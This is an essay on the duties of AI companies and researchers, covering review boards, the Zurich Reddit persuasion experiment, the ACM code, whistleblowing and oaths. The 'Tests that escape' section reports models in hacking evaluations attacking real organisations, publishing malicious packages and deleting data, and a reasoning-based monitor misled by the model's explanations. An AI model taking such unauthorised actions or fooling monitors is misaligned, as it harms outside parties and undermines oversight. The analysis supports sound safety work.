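Unfairness is a better excuse for not helping than for harming. Liam Murphy argues that people who do their share of helping others need not make up for those who do nothing. But a factory may not poison a river just because other factories do, even if clean disposal puts it at a disadvantage. A company should therefore keep any safeguard that protects people even when no other company uses it, such as a procedure for responding to its own suicidal users. If a safeguard achieves almost nothing until everyone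 adopts it, the duty to adopt it alone is much weaker, but the company plausibly has a duty to seek a joint rule instead, since otherwise it could benefit indefinitely from a problem it says it wants to solve.

Acting alone may also harm a company less than it fears. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Many things move share prices, and six weeks is a short delay, so this is weak evidence about a long pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that good practices spread because they attract staff whom rivals also want. Amodei has an obvious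 interest in this account, but he also asks for laws that would bind every frontier developer, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Some people distrust such requests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and hurt its competitors. The investor David Sacks objects that China would not adopt the same constraints (reported in Fortune, 2026). Lawmakers can partly meet the first objection by exempting small developers whose models pose little danger. The second is a stronger objection to a long pause than to required safety tests, which would slow American companies much less.

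Antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a leading AI company's offer to slow down if others "did so in a verifiable manner", and discusses whether a coordinated pause would be lawful. An earlier Lawfare article warns that fear of an investigation can deter even useful cooperation on safety.

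This is a good reason for companies to get legal advice before agreeing to a pause, but it does not excuse them from seeking joint rules. Under a doctrine from 1961, American competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made such a request in July, asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Each company can also decide on its own to keep a safeguard.

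A company could pretend to meet a duty to seek joint rules by giving a few speeches, so the duty should come with conditions. A company that relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor could be required to send the regulator its evidence, let an outside expert check its comparison with the competitor, and publish the text of a rule it would accept for everyone. If the competitor later adopts the safeguard, the company should have to restore its own by a deadline.

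## What do researchers owe before they run or publish a study?

Researchers can harm people long before a product is ready for release. They may deceive or endanger the people they study, and in 2026 several companies' models broke into strangers' computers during tests. Medicine has the most developed rules for research, and universities apply a version of them to other fields.

### Consent and review boards

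A national commission wrote HHS's *Belmont Report* in the 1970s in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from poor Black men with syphilis. The *Belmont Report* draws a practical requirement from each of three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, instead of using whoever is easiest to recruit or manipulate.

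The commission admitted a difficulty with the rule against harm. Doctors can avoid harmful treatments only if somebody has found out which ones are harmful, and finding out may expose people to harm.

Some studies would not work if the subjects knew everything about them. The commission allowed researchers to withhold information on three conditions:

1. The study truly cannot achieve its goals otherwise.
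2. The undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.
3. The researchers have an adequate plan to debrief the subjects, where appropriate, and give them the results.

The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, puts these principles into practice through institutional review boards. According to HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or forbid it. Researchers must get approval before they change the design, and the institution must report serious breaches to the government. These rules contain nearly all the parts of a usable duty.

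### What the boards leave out

The Common Rule protects the people researchers study. Suppose one team interviews 30 lonely users of a company's AI assistant. Another team uses public posts to train a chatbot that people find hard to stop talking to, then publishes the method. The interviews fall under the rule, though a board might exempt them from full review. The chatbot may need no review, but it could eventually affect far more people.

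The rule also tells boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This limit is reasonable, because a board that could reject a study over what voters might do with the findings could suppress any research its members disliked. But it also leaves nobody responsible for considering foreseeable misuse.

*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (SACHRP, 2022) recommends that review boards also consider people who are not subjects but face more than minimal risk, such as the sexual partner of someone in a vaccine trial. This would help only if a board is already reviewing the study. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, acknowledged that findings from anonymous data can harm whole communities, but it left sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to address that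 problem together.

Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) cites a 2021 count in which only 13.9 per cent of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. Companies have even more freedom to skip this review, because the Common Rule mainly applies to research that the federal government conducts or funds.

### The Zurich experiment

An ethics committee did review the best-known recent case. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling the members or the moderators. People there post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to a comment that succeeds.

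*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) randomly assigned each post to one of three types of reply. Models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Written from the post alone | 17% |
| Written with the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from their past posts | 18% |
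| Written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% |

The results are striking, but the team discarded 583 of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If some people deleted their posts because of the replies, the percentages could be misleading. Profiling people, perhaps the most intrusive part of the study, made no clear difference to persuasion.

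In an experiment on Reddit, accounts that published AI-generated posts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". A researcher at Cornell argued that it had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The university replied that the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

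On the counterfactual account, someone who read a good argument and never learned its source may have been no worse off. Much of the distress came when people found out, but the researchers had always planned to tell them, so they should have counted that distress among the study's likely effects.

The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. That may be a reason not to warn each member, but it does not explain why they could not ask the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares studying the forum to research in a school, where researchers first ask the administration. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for members to withdraw their data afterwards. Hurst thinks that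 posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, although a committee might not have foreseen it.

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the Zurich committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The researchers broke the forum's ban on AI comments anyway. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" and that the university was not responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began. The team's own summary nevertheless said that the university's committee had approved the study.

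The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to coordinate with online communities before experiments. These changes should help, but the main weakness was that researchers could ignore the committee's advice. A committee needs the power to forbid a study, and its decision should still apply if the researcher changes jobs.

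### Stanford ties ethics to grant money

Stanford has tried to cover harms to society through its Ethics and Society Review, which requires applicants to the university's AI institute to discuss their project's risks with a faculty panel before they receive a grant. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), written by the program's designers, describes its first year.

Applicants write a statement that names the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They state principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows those principles. The designers began requiring specific remedies because early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. At least two panel members read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel can ask for changes or advise against funding, but the institute makes the final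 decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41, which could mean either that every project improved enough or that the panel's standards were low.

Some of the changes look substantial. The panel worried that an AI tutor trained to keep students engaged would focus on the students who were easiest to engage. The researchers promised to test it with diverse groups and to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team was building sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The panel was satisfied when the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, though those explanations might do little to restrain such an employer.

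In a survey of the small projects, 58 per cent of respondents said that the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to repeat it. But a third of the lead researchers did not respond, and the survey had no comparison group. The survey is decent evidence that researchers found the process useful, but weaker evidence that it prevented harm. Stanford has kept the requirement, and Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* calls for a one-page statement.

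The review's best feature is its timing, because applicants can still change what they build. Other funders could copy it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that these funders' forms tend to ask about public benefits and give applicants little incentive to mention harms.

### Impact statements and ethics flags

Conferences intervene much later. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of 300 of these statements and found that authors discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers and found that authors also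 varied in how willing they were to discuss harms alongside benefits.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021 and still uses one. Authors must say whether they discuss negative effects on society, whether they have safeguards for releasing risky models or data, and whether a review board approved any research on people. They can answer "no" if they explain why, so the checklist requires them to consider these questions but places few limits on the research itself.

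Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether ethical criticism changes research at ICLR, another leading AI conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which authors withdrew or the conference rejected 1,857. They then traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared the two:

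| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17 per cent changed the research itself, for example by removing identifying details or adding safety tests. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

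The figure probably understates the effect of flags. It leaves out projects that authors abandoned, as well as accepted papers, where the conference had more leverage. Some flags may also have been mistaken. Even so, a rejected author can apparently ignore a valid objection and hope that the next reviewers miss it. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. This would take little effort and seems well worth trying. They also want conferences to review research plans before the experiments begin.

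### Does AI research lack a conscience?

The political philosopher Rob Reich thinks AI lacks the professional norms that make such rules work. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), he compares the field to "a late-stage teenager" and contrasts it with gene editing. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, helped bring biologists together to agree on a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher later edited embryos anyway, other scientists shunned him, journals refused his papers and China imprisoned him. Reich doubts that an AI scientist who built a system to predict criminality from faces would suffer professionally at all.

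AI researchers are not quite so tolerant. In 2020, more than a thousand people signed an open letter against publishing a paper on that subject, and the publisher, Springer Nature, said it had rejected the paper. Still, losing one publication is a much milder penalty than losing a career. Biology's norms have limits too, since the moratorium did not stop the embryos from being edited.

Daniel Roy, a computer scientist, calls the analogy between medicine and AI "too impoverished" to guide research (D'Agostino, 2022, *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*). One difference is that editing an embryo is a specific act that other biologists can recognise and condemn, whereas an AI method may have thousands of uses. Reich also says that medicine's norms cannot simply be applied to AI. The comparison works best for equally specific conduct, such as having a chatbot pose as a trauma counsellor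 without anyone's consent.

### When to withhold results

Biologists have had to decide what to do with research that could help someone cause a pandemic. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in 2012. That year the government introduced reviews of federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily. Early review is better than relying on journals, because the dangerous pathogen may already exist by the time a paper reaches an editor.

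OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two other researchers had released their own version of the full model. The delay gave people some time to study the risks, but withholding a result only works until someone else reproduces it.

Openness can also improve safety, because other researchers can find mistakes and potential victims can prepare. Secrecy can leave a few large companies with knowledge that nobody else can check. In computer security, researchers often compromise by telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing after about 90 days. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that this works less well for much of AI research, because a company can fix software faster than society can adapt to a new form of manipulation.

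A researcher can sometimes warn people about a harm without publishing instructions for causing it. Suppose someone discovers which companion persona makes users most dependent. They could publish the size of the effect, which would help regulators and users, but share the exact instructions only with people who need to check the finding, since publishing them would help companies that want to keep lonely people subscribed.

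The Zurich moderators opposed publication for a different reason, which was that the researchers had obtained their results wrongly. The university thought that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance. That argument has some force, but the summary was already public, so the public lost relatively little without a journal article, and the researchers lost part of the reward for breaking the rules.

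### Tests that escape

Before releasing a model, companies often ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice machine, to test whether it can break into computers. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

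All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Another attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. A third stopped when it recognised the systems were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test. The fourth broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

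Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. If a test exists partly to find out whether a model has good judgement, the developer cannot rely on that judgement and has to make the test safe even if the model behaves badly.

The Belmont commission's difficulty applies here, since somebody must test dangerous abilities in order to guard against them. But the organisations that the models attacked had never volunteered. Review boards would probably not have considered them either, because the research was about software. The incidents suggest at least four duties for companies and their testing partners:

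| What went wrong | Duty | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was connected to the internet | Confirm before every run that the model cannot reach outside systems | Inspect the connection logs |
| The instructions did not say which systems the model could attack, and one model could not abandon its task | Name the permitted targets and provide a way to stop | Read the instructions and try the stop procedure |
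| Anthropic discovered the attacks only when it searched old records | Monitor tests as they run, with the power to halt them | Stage a harmless escape and see whether the monitor catches it |
| Anthropic found an incident from January in August | Search the records soon after each test and notify anyone affected | Compare the dates of the test, the discovery and the notice |

The monitor should not rely only on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old records, one that read the reasoning missed the malicious package because the model's explanations led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught these behaviours reliably.

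Complete isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. When a test needs internet access, the network itself should block connections to every system not on an approved list. If a model still damages an outsider's system, the company should pay for the damage without making the victim prove that the company was careless, since the victim had no say in the risk.

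Anthropic notified the affected parties, set new requirements for partners and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These were the right steps, but a less conscientious company might have skipped them.

### Does Europe's research exemption apply?

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

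The exemption arguably applies because the companies were testing models before release. But the Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real systems. The companies can reply that they intended to run simulations. The Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, and on that reading an accident would not count as real-world testing.

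The Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks also covers risks from development, and exempting everything before release would make that duty much less effective. The companies' reading may fit the definition of real-world testing better, but it would give the least protection when a model is least understood and its safeguards are switched off.

Even if the exemption applies, other EU and national laws still do. But laws against hacking may not cover the exempted conduct, because they usually require intent. Lawmakers could make the exemption end as soon as a test reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. A company would then have a strong reason to check the connection before starting the test.

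## What do computing's own codes ask, and do codes change what people do?

AI developers and researchers also belong to the wider computing profession. Its main professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and the current one in June 2018. Principle 1.2 of the current code, "Avoid harm", comes with several paragraphs of explanation, unlike most AI guidelines.

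Suppose an engineer at the company with the AI assistant belongs to ACM. An internal trial suggests that the companion persona makes some users lonelier, and the engineer sees the results. The code that ACM (2018) published fills in most of the seven parts of a usable duty:

| Part of the duty | Principle 1.2 and related principles |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | Every computing professional, including students |
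| To whom | Everyone affected by the professional's decisions |
| What triggers it | Any "negative consequences", or any sign of a risk that might result in harm |
| What that party must do | Consider effects in advance, minimise harm, undo or mitigate unintended harm, justify intentional harm, report risks |
| How well | "As much as possible", following generally accepted best practices |
| How the party shows compliance | Open in 1.2, though other principles call for professional review and thorough evaluations |
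| What follows a breach | ACM can discipline its members and expel them |

The duty to mitigate harm applies very broadly, since even a persona that only bores people has negative consequences. The duty is also strict if the engineer reads "as much as possible" literally. The surest way to meet it is then to withdraw the persona, even if the persona helps four times as many people as it hurts.

The code also addresses individuals, but companies make most of the decisions. The engineer probably did not choose the persona and may have no authority to remove it. Principle 1.2 requires "those responsible" to undo unintended harm without explaining who they are, so it does little to solve the problem of many hands.

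Principle 2.5 is more precise. It requires "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers must reassess those risks frequently while the system is in use, or not deploy it. The company would have to keep measuring the assistant's effects after release. It would also struggle to justify publishing the weights, because it could not reassess the risks of copies it cannot monitor.

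The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted its own code in January 2019. In Principle 1.2, AAAI changed "computing professional" to "AI professional" and otherwise kept ACM's wording. It could also have named harms typical of AI there, since it rewrote part of the principle on privacy.

### A late change about intentional harm

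Most of the dispute over Principle 1.2 concerns one sentence, which ACM (2017) showed as an addition in its annotated comparison of the second and third drafts. Under that sentence, when harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that the harm is ethically justified and minimise unintended harm. ACM explained in a footnote that the code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry". Communications of the ACM gave readers until 10 February 2018 to comment.

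The drafters faced a problem because a flat rule against harm would forbid writing software for missiles and would also forbid a security team from disabling a criminal's server. Many people think some of this work is justified.

Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, argued that the new sentence permitted too much. He compared it with the doctrine of double effect, which some philosophers use to judge acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. On a standard version, such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

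1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

The last condition is called proportionality. In the usual example, a pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing the explosion will kill civilians nearby. The doctrine may permit this, but it forbids killing the same civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, because their deaths would then be the means of forcing the surrender.

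The third draft distinguished intended from unintended harm but left out proportionality and told professionals to minimise only unintended harm. Becker imagines a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. He argues that the draft would favour the hydrogen bomb, because the team would not have to minimise the harm it intended. His argument goes too far, since the team would still have had to justify that harm, and a hydrogen bomb would also cause plenty of unintended harm. But the draft did have a gap, which ACM closed in the final version by requiring professionals to minimise all harm. Becker had criticised the draft publicly, though he says it is unclear what caused the change.

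The final code still has no proportionality test. Its requirement to minimise harm does not replace one, because the least harmful way of doing something can still do more harm than good. ACM could reply that showing a harm to be "ethically justified" already requires weighing it against the good it does. That is probably right, but engineers would have to infer this requirement themselves.

For AI, the more serious gap concerns harm that a developer foresees but does not intend. The company does not want its persona to make anyone lonelier, but after the trial it expects this to happen to about 10,000 users. Principle 1.2 requires a justification only for intentional harm. If the company reads "as much as possible" loosely, it can choose the gentlest version of the persona and never ask whether the persona is worth releasing. The proportionality condition in double effect is mainly meant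 for side effects like this one.

### Who decides that a harm is justified?

Becker also objected that the code lets people approve their own harmful projects. A researcher who wants to expose human subjects to more than minimal risk has to persuade a review board, but Principle 1.2 leaves the justification to "those responsible".

One of ACM's own examples supports this objection. In a fictional case in the code's booklet, a web host named Rogue refuses to shut down criminals who use its servers. Security companies and government bodies write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the criminals' software. ACM finds the worm's purpose consistent with the code, provided that the team confines it to Rogue's systems and protects innocent customers. ACM does not require anyone outside the team to agree, even though the worm could escape to other networks. In a similar real incident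 in 2008, another company cut off the host's internet connection, which disrupted several of the world's largest networks of hijacked computers at much less risk.

An independent reviewer might be too slow during an attack. But few AI releases are emergencies, so a company usually has time to ask one whether the benefits justify the harm.

The definition's wording provides another way to avoid the duty. All of ACM's examples of harm include the word "unjustified", as in "unjustified physical or mental injury". Someone who considers an injury justified could conclude that it is not harm and ignore the rest of the principle. Becker traces the word to older versions of the code, which did not discuss intentional harm. ACM kept it in the final text but could delete it without losing anything, because a separate sentence now deals with justification.

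Becker thinks "generally accepted best practices" is also too low a standard, because accepted practices have produced biased algorithms. Judge Hand rejected industry custom as a defence for a similar reason. The final version lets professionals depart from best practice for "a compelling ethical reason", but does not require them to improve on it.

His broadest complaint was that ACM had accommodated the weapons industry without a proper debate. But ACM has not treated the sentence as general permission to build weapons. Its *Case Study* on automated weapons describes Q Industries, a fictional contractor whose vehicles use tear gas and acoustic weapons against people who seem threatening. Q then agrees to add lethal force. ACM concludes that the harm is not justified and that Q violated Principle 1.2.

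### What ACM can do to a member

Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022, a complaint normally has to arrive within 180 days of the violation. The chair of the ethics committee can dismiss it, offer the member a way to resolve it, or begin an inquiry that should take about six months. If the member disputes the result, ACM's governing council can hear the case. The council decides whether the violation more likely than not occurred, and it needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members to impose a penalty. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to bans on publishing, suspension and expulsion. Appeals went to the president under the 2022 procedures but now go to ACM's Appeals Committee.

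This procedure protects the accused member reasonably well, but it is a weak check on AI development. ACM cannot discipline the company, and an expelled engineer can keep working, because nobody needs ACM membership or a licence to build AI. ACM may also decline a complaint if the conduct is the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation, which is often the case with the most serious AI harms. The 180-day limit is poorly suited to loneliness that builds up over a year, although the chair can waive it.

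ACM keeps the proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. Some people think it should reveal more about the violations it finds, according to Communications of the ACM. Secrecy protects members who are falsely accused, but it keeps other engineers from learning what the code requires in practice. ACM could publish the facts and reasoning without the names.

### When is an engineer obliged to report a risk?

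Principle 1.2 also requires professionals to report any signs of risk that might result in harm. The second draft limited this duty to serious harm, and the third removed the limit. If leaders do not act, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The engineer who has seen the persona's trial results would still need to know when whistleblowing becomes necessary and whom to tell.

The philosopher Richard De George gave a more exact answer in the 1980s. On his account, employees may go public if a product threatens serious harm to the public, they have told their superior, and they have tried the other channels inside the company without success. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change.

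The engineer has the evidence, since a randomised trial is about as convincing as such evidence gets. It is much harder to know whether publicity would change anything. Michael Davis argued in the 1990s that the duty to speak out does not depend on whether it would. He held that people must speak out when their own work contributes to a serious wrong, because silence would make them complicit. The engineer who built the persona would then have a duty that a colleague in payroll lacks. Davis's account fits a norm against harming better than De George's does, but the engineer must still judge whether the company is doing something seriously wrong.

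In ACM's weapons case, several of Q's engineers resign and plan to speak publicly, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM considers both the engineers' actions and the lawsuit justified. It expects the engineers to accept the consequences, so a whistleblower can be ruined for doing what the code recommends.

### What protection do AI employees have?

The law gives some AI employees more protection. California's SB 53 covers people at frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly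 updates to anyone who uses it. An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report through internal or official channels, but protects those who go public mainly if earlier reports produced no adequate response or the danger is imminent.

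None of this clearly protects the engineer. Loneliness is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, people who build personas are not usually responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the company may not have broken any law. ACM's duty to report therefore covers much more than the law clearly protects. A legislature could narrow this gap by protecting any employee who gives a regulator documented evidence of serious harm to users.

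Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. In 2024, journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model gains most of its general abilities. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

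Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, which is a good reason to think he was sincere but does not show that he was right.

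Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but did not resign. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

Coxon's resignation was closer to a protest than to whistleblowing, although many people called him a whistleblower. He revealed little that the companies were hiding, and their leaders had already issued similar warnings. Public posts about a race between companies would probably not qualify for protection under SB 53, and the law may not cover a pretraining researcher. His resignation showed the public how seriously people inside the companies take the danger, but Hubinger could confirm this while still working there.

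Refusing to do harmful work has a stronger basis in non-maleficence than reporting it does, because refusing is declining to cause harm, while reporting a colleague's dangerous project is trying to prevent it. Under ACM's Principle 2.6, a professional's own ethical judgement is the final guide to whether to accept an assignment. If people should give up more to avoid doing harm than to prevent it, an engineer whose visa depends on the job may have a good excuse for not going to the press, but a weaker one for building something they believe will seriously injure people.

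A person who can refuse one project may not have to leave. Coxon worked in pretraining, where he could hardly have refused to help make models more capable, so his realistic choices were to resign or move to other work. Hubinger's job is to make the models safer. The two can agree about the danger and still have different duties, because a researcher who adds to a risk needs a better reason to stay than one who is trying to reduce it.

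The usual reason to stay is that a less careful person would take the job. Bernard Williams's unemployed chemist faced the same argument, which matters in both cases but doesn't settle the question. The argument is weaker if the company would struggle to replace the person, or if the person's presence reassures outsiders more than it should. Someone seems obliged to leave when they have good evidence that their own work contributes to serious, unjustified harm, have raised the problem, and cannot get different work at the company.

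Rozen reported that alarm about AI grew after Coxon left, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause its development. But Rozen also reported that the duty of care senators were debating was unlikely to become law. It is hard to identify any safeguard that exists because Coxon resigned. This counts against a duty to speak out on De George's account, but not on Davis's.

### Does reading the ACM code change decisions?

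In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects choices more ordinary than Coxon's. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a company. They told about half of each group, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

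Everyone then considered 11 situations and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure". The topics included collecting user data, honesty to customers and responsibility to report. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. The counts for the emissions case are especially discouraging:

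| Group | Would write the cheating software |
|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 |
| Students not shown the code | 7 of 34 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 |
| Professionals not shown the code | 21 of 56 |

However, the groups were small. Among the professionals, the share was 43 per cent with the code and 38 per cent without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the code's effect runs from a decrease of about 13 percentage points to an increase of about 24. The experiment is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

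The study also tested something quite narrow. The comparison group had heard about strong ethical standards too, so the result shows only that adding the code's text had no detectable further effect. Nobody's job or bonus was at stake. An AI developer who discusses the code with colleagues for years might behave differently from someone who has just skimmed it. McNamara and colleagues cite studies in other fields with mixed results, and several of those studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

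McNamara and colleagues also suggest that familiar stories may help developers see the consequences of their decisions. In their study, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software. But students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so a proper test would assign the stories at random. A company could run one cheaply in its own training, using the Hugging Face break-in or the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

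### Oaths against cheating

Taking an oath means making a promise, not just reading a text. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths, most of which experts had proposed, on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played a game in which they could keep more real money by evading a tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the best one cut evasion nearly in half. The other eleven had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best.

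With almost 1,000 people for each oath, this experiment could detect effects that McNamara and colleagues would have missed. It also measured actual cheating, although for small sums. But the players knew exactly what honesty required, and the temptation came soon after the promise. Two years after swearing to avoid harm, a developer may have to decide whether a small rise in loneliness justifies withdrawing a popular feature, a question the oath does not settle.

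The result therefore supports a narrower use of oaths. Before a release, the people who ran the safety tests could sign a statement that they have reported every result, including the bad ones. That promise is specific and comes when someone might be tempted to leave something out. The company should test the wording first, since half the oaths in the experiment had no detectable effect.

A well-known 2012 paper gives another reason for caution about signatures. It reported that people cheated less when they signed an honesty declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The original researchers and others failed to reproduce the effect in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over fabricated data.

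Since 2015, everyone who works for a Dutch bank has had to take an oath that includes a promise to put customers' interests first, and a disciplinary body can fine or ban people who break the rules. Utz Weitzel and Michael Kirchler reported that, in an experiment, reminding Dutch financial advisers of the oath moved their decisions towards the client's interests. This is closer to the position of AI developers, because the participants were professionals with divided loyalties. However, the experiment measured the effect of a reminder on people who had already sworn the oath. No comparable group of Dutch bankers was exempt, so researchers cannot easily measure the effect of the oath itself or separate it from the effect of the threat of a fine.

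### Instructions for coding agents

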